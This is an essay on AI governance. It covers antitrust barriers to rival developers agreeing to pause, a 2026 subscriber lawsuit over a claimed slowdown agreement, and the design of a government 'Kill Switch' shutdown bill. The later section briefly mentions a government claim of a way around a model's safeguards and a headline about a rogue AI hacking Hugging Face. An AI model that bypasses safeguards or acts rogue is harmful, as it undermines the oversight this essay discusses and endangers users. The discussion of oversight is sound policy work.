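A developer that pauses alone may lose customers to rivals that don't. If chief executives agreed to pause together, they could violate US antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement to limit output much like an agreement to fix prices.

If the heads of three AI companies agreed to delay their next models for six months, their customers would pay the same subscription for older models, and none of the three would have to fear losing them. Even if the executives were thinking only of safety, that may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an association of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding because it said low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the association couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition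 itself was harmful.

Chatbot subscribers brought such a claim against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had published his first call for pacing on 12 September, and Sam Altman had agreed within hours.

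The subscribers will need more than that. Companies may generally join together to ask the government for a law, even one that would limit competition, and similar behaviour by rivals doesn't prove an agreement. But the suit may make executives more careful. It gives a chief executive who wants to pause a reason not to ask a rival to do the same, even though the rival's answer might determine whether the company can afford to pause.

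Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work needn't wait for one. Critics saw the waiver request as a pretext. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) included a demand that the companies stop pretending they need the law suspended to "form a cartel". In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

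Guidance seems the better choice when developers want to share test results or warn one another about an attack, but it probably wouldn't protect an agreement to stop training. The voluntary accord that the companies signed at the White House on 29 September doesn't protect one either, since official encouragement doesn't by itself make an agreement between competitors legal. A law that required every developer to stop at the same threshold would avoid the problem, because the developers wouldn't need to agree with one another.

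### An authority with no shares to lose

The June 2026 order supports both main worries about government power. According to Anthropic, the government gave only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, and other public models could find the same minor flaws. If that's correct, officials withdrew a product from hundreds of millions of people over a danger they had misunderstood. But Anthropic had a large financial interest in that conclusion, and outsiders couldn't check the company's account because the government published neither its order nor its evidence.

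The secrecy also encouraged suspicion about the government's motives. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting the company, though nobody has shown that it was. The Kill Switch bill would leave the decision to a member of the president's cabinet, which The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* called "the catch".

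Officials, however, don't lose a bonus or the value of their shares if a model isn't released. They have other interests, such as economic growth, competition with China and the next election, but these don't depend on one company's launch date. An authority can therefore be useful without understanding a model better than its developer does. As in the earlier example of three officers who all wanted the same launch, even an average reviewer with no stake in the launch can catch many more dangers.

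That benefit depends on the reviewer seeing the evidence. Evaluators inside the companies would help, and so would a duty to report a refusal to act, like the one banks have. The political danger calls for different protections, such as published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal. Anthropic asked for much the same in June, when it accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

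The Kill Switch bill has some of these protections. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

The bill has no rule on when an order expires or what the company must show to get it lifted. Inside an AI company, the person who decides whether to restart a model may be the one who most wants to, whereas in a government department perhaps nobody would want to approve a restart, because an official gets little credit if the model behaves well and most of the blame if it doesn't. European law gives a bank's temporary administrator a fixed term, so that someone has to justify an extension. A shutdown order could likewise expire after 30 days unless the Secretary renewed it and gave reasons.
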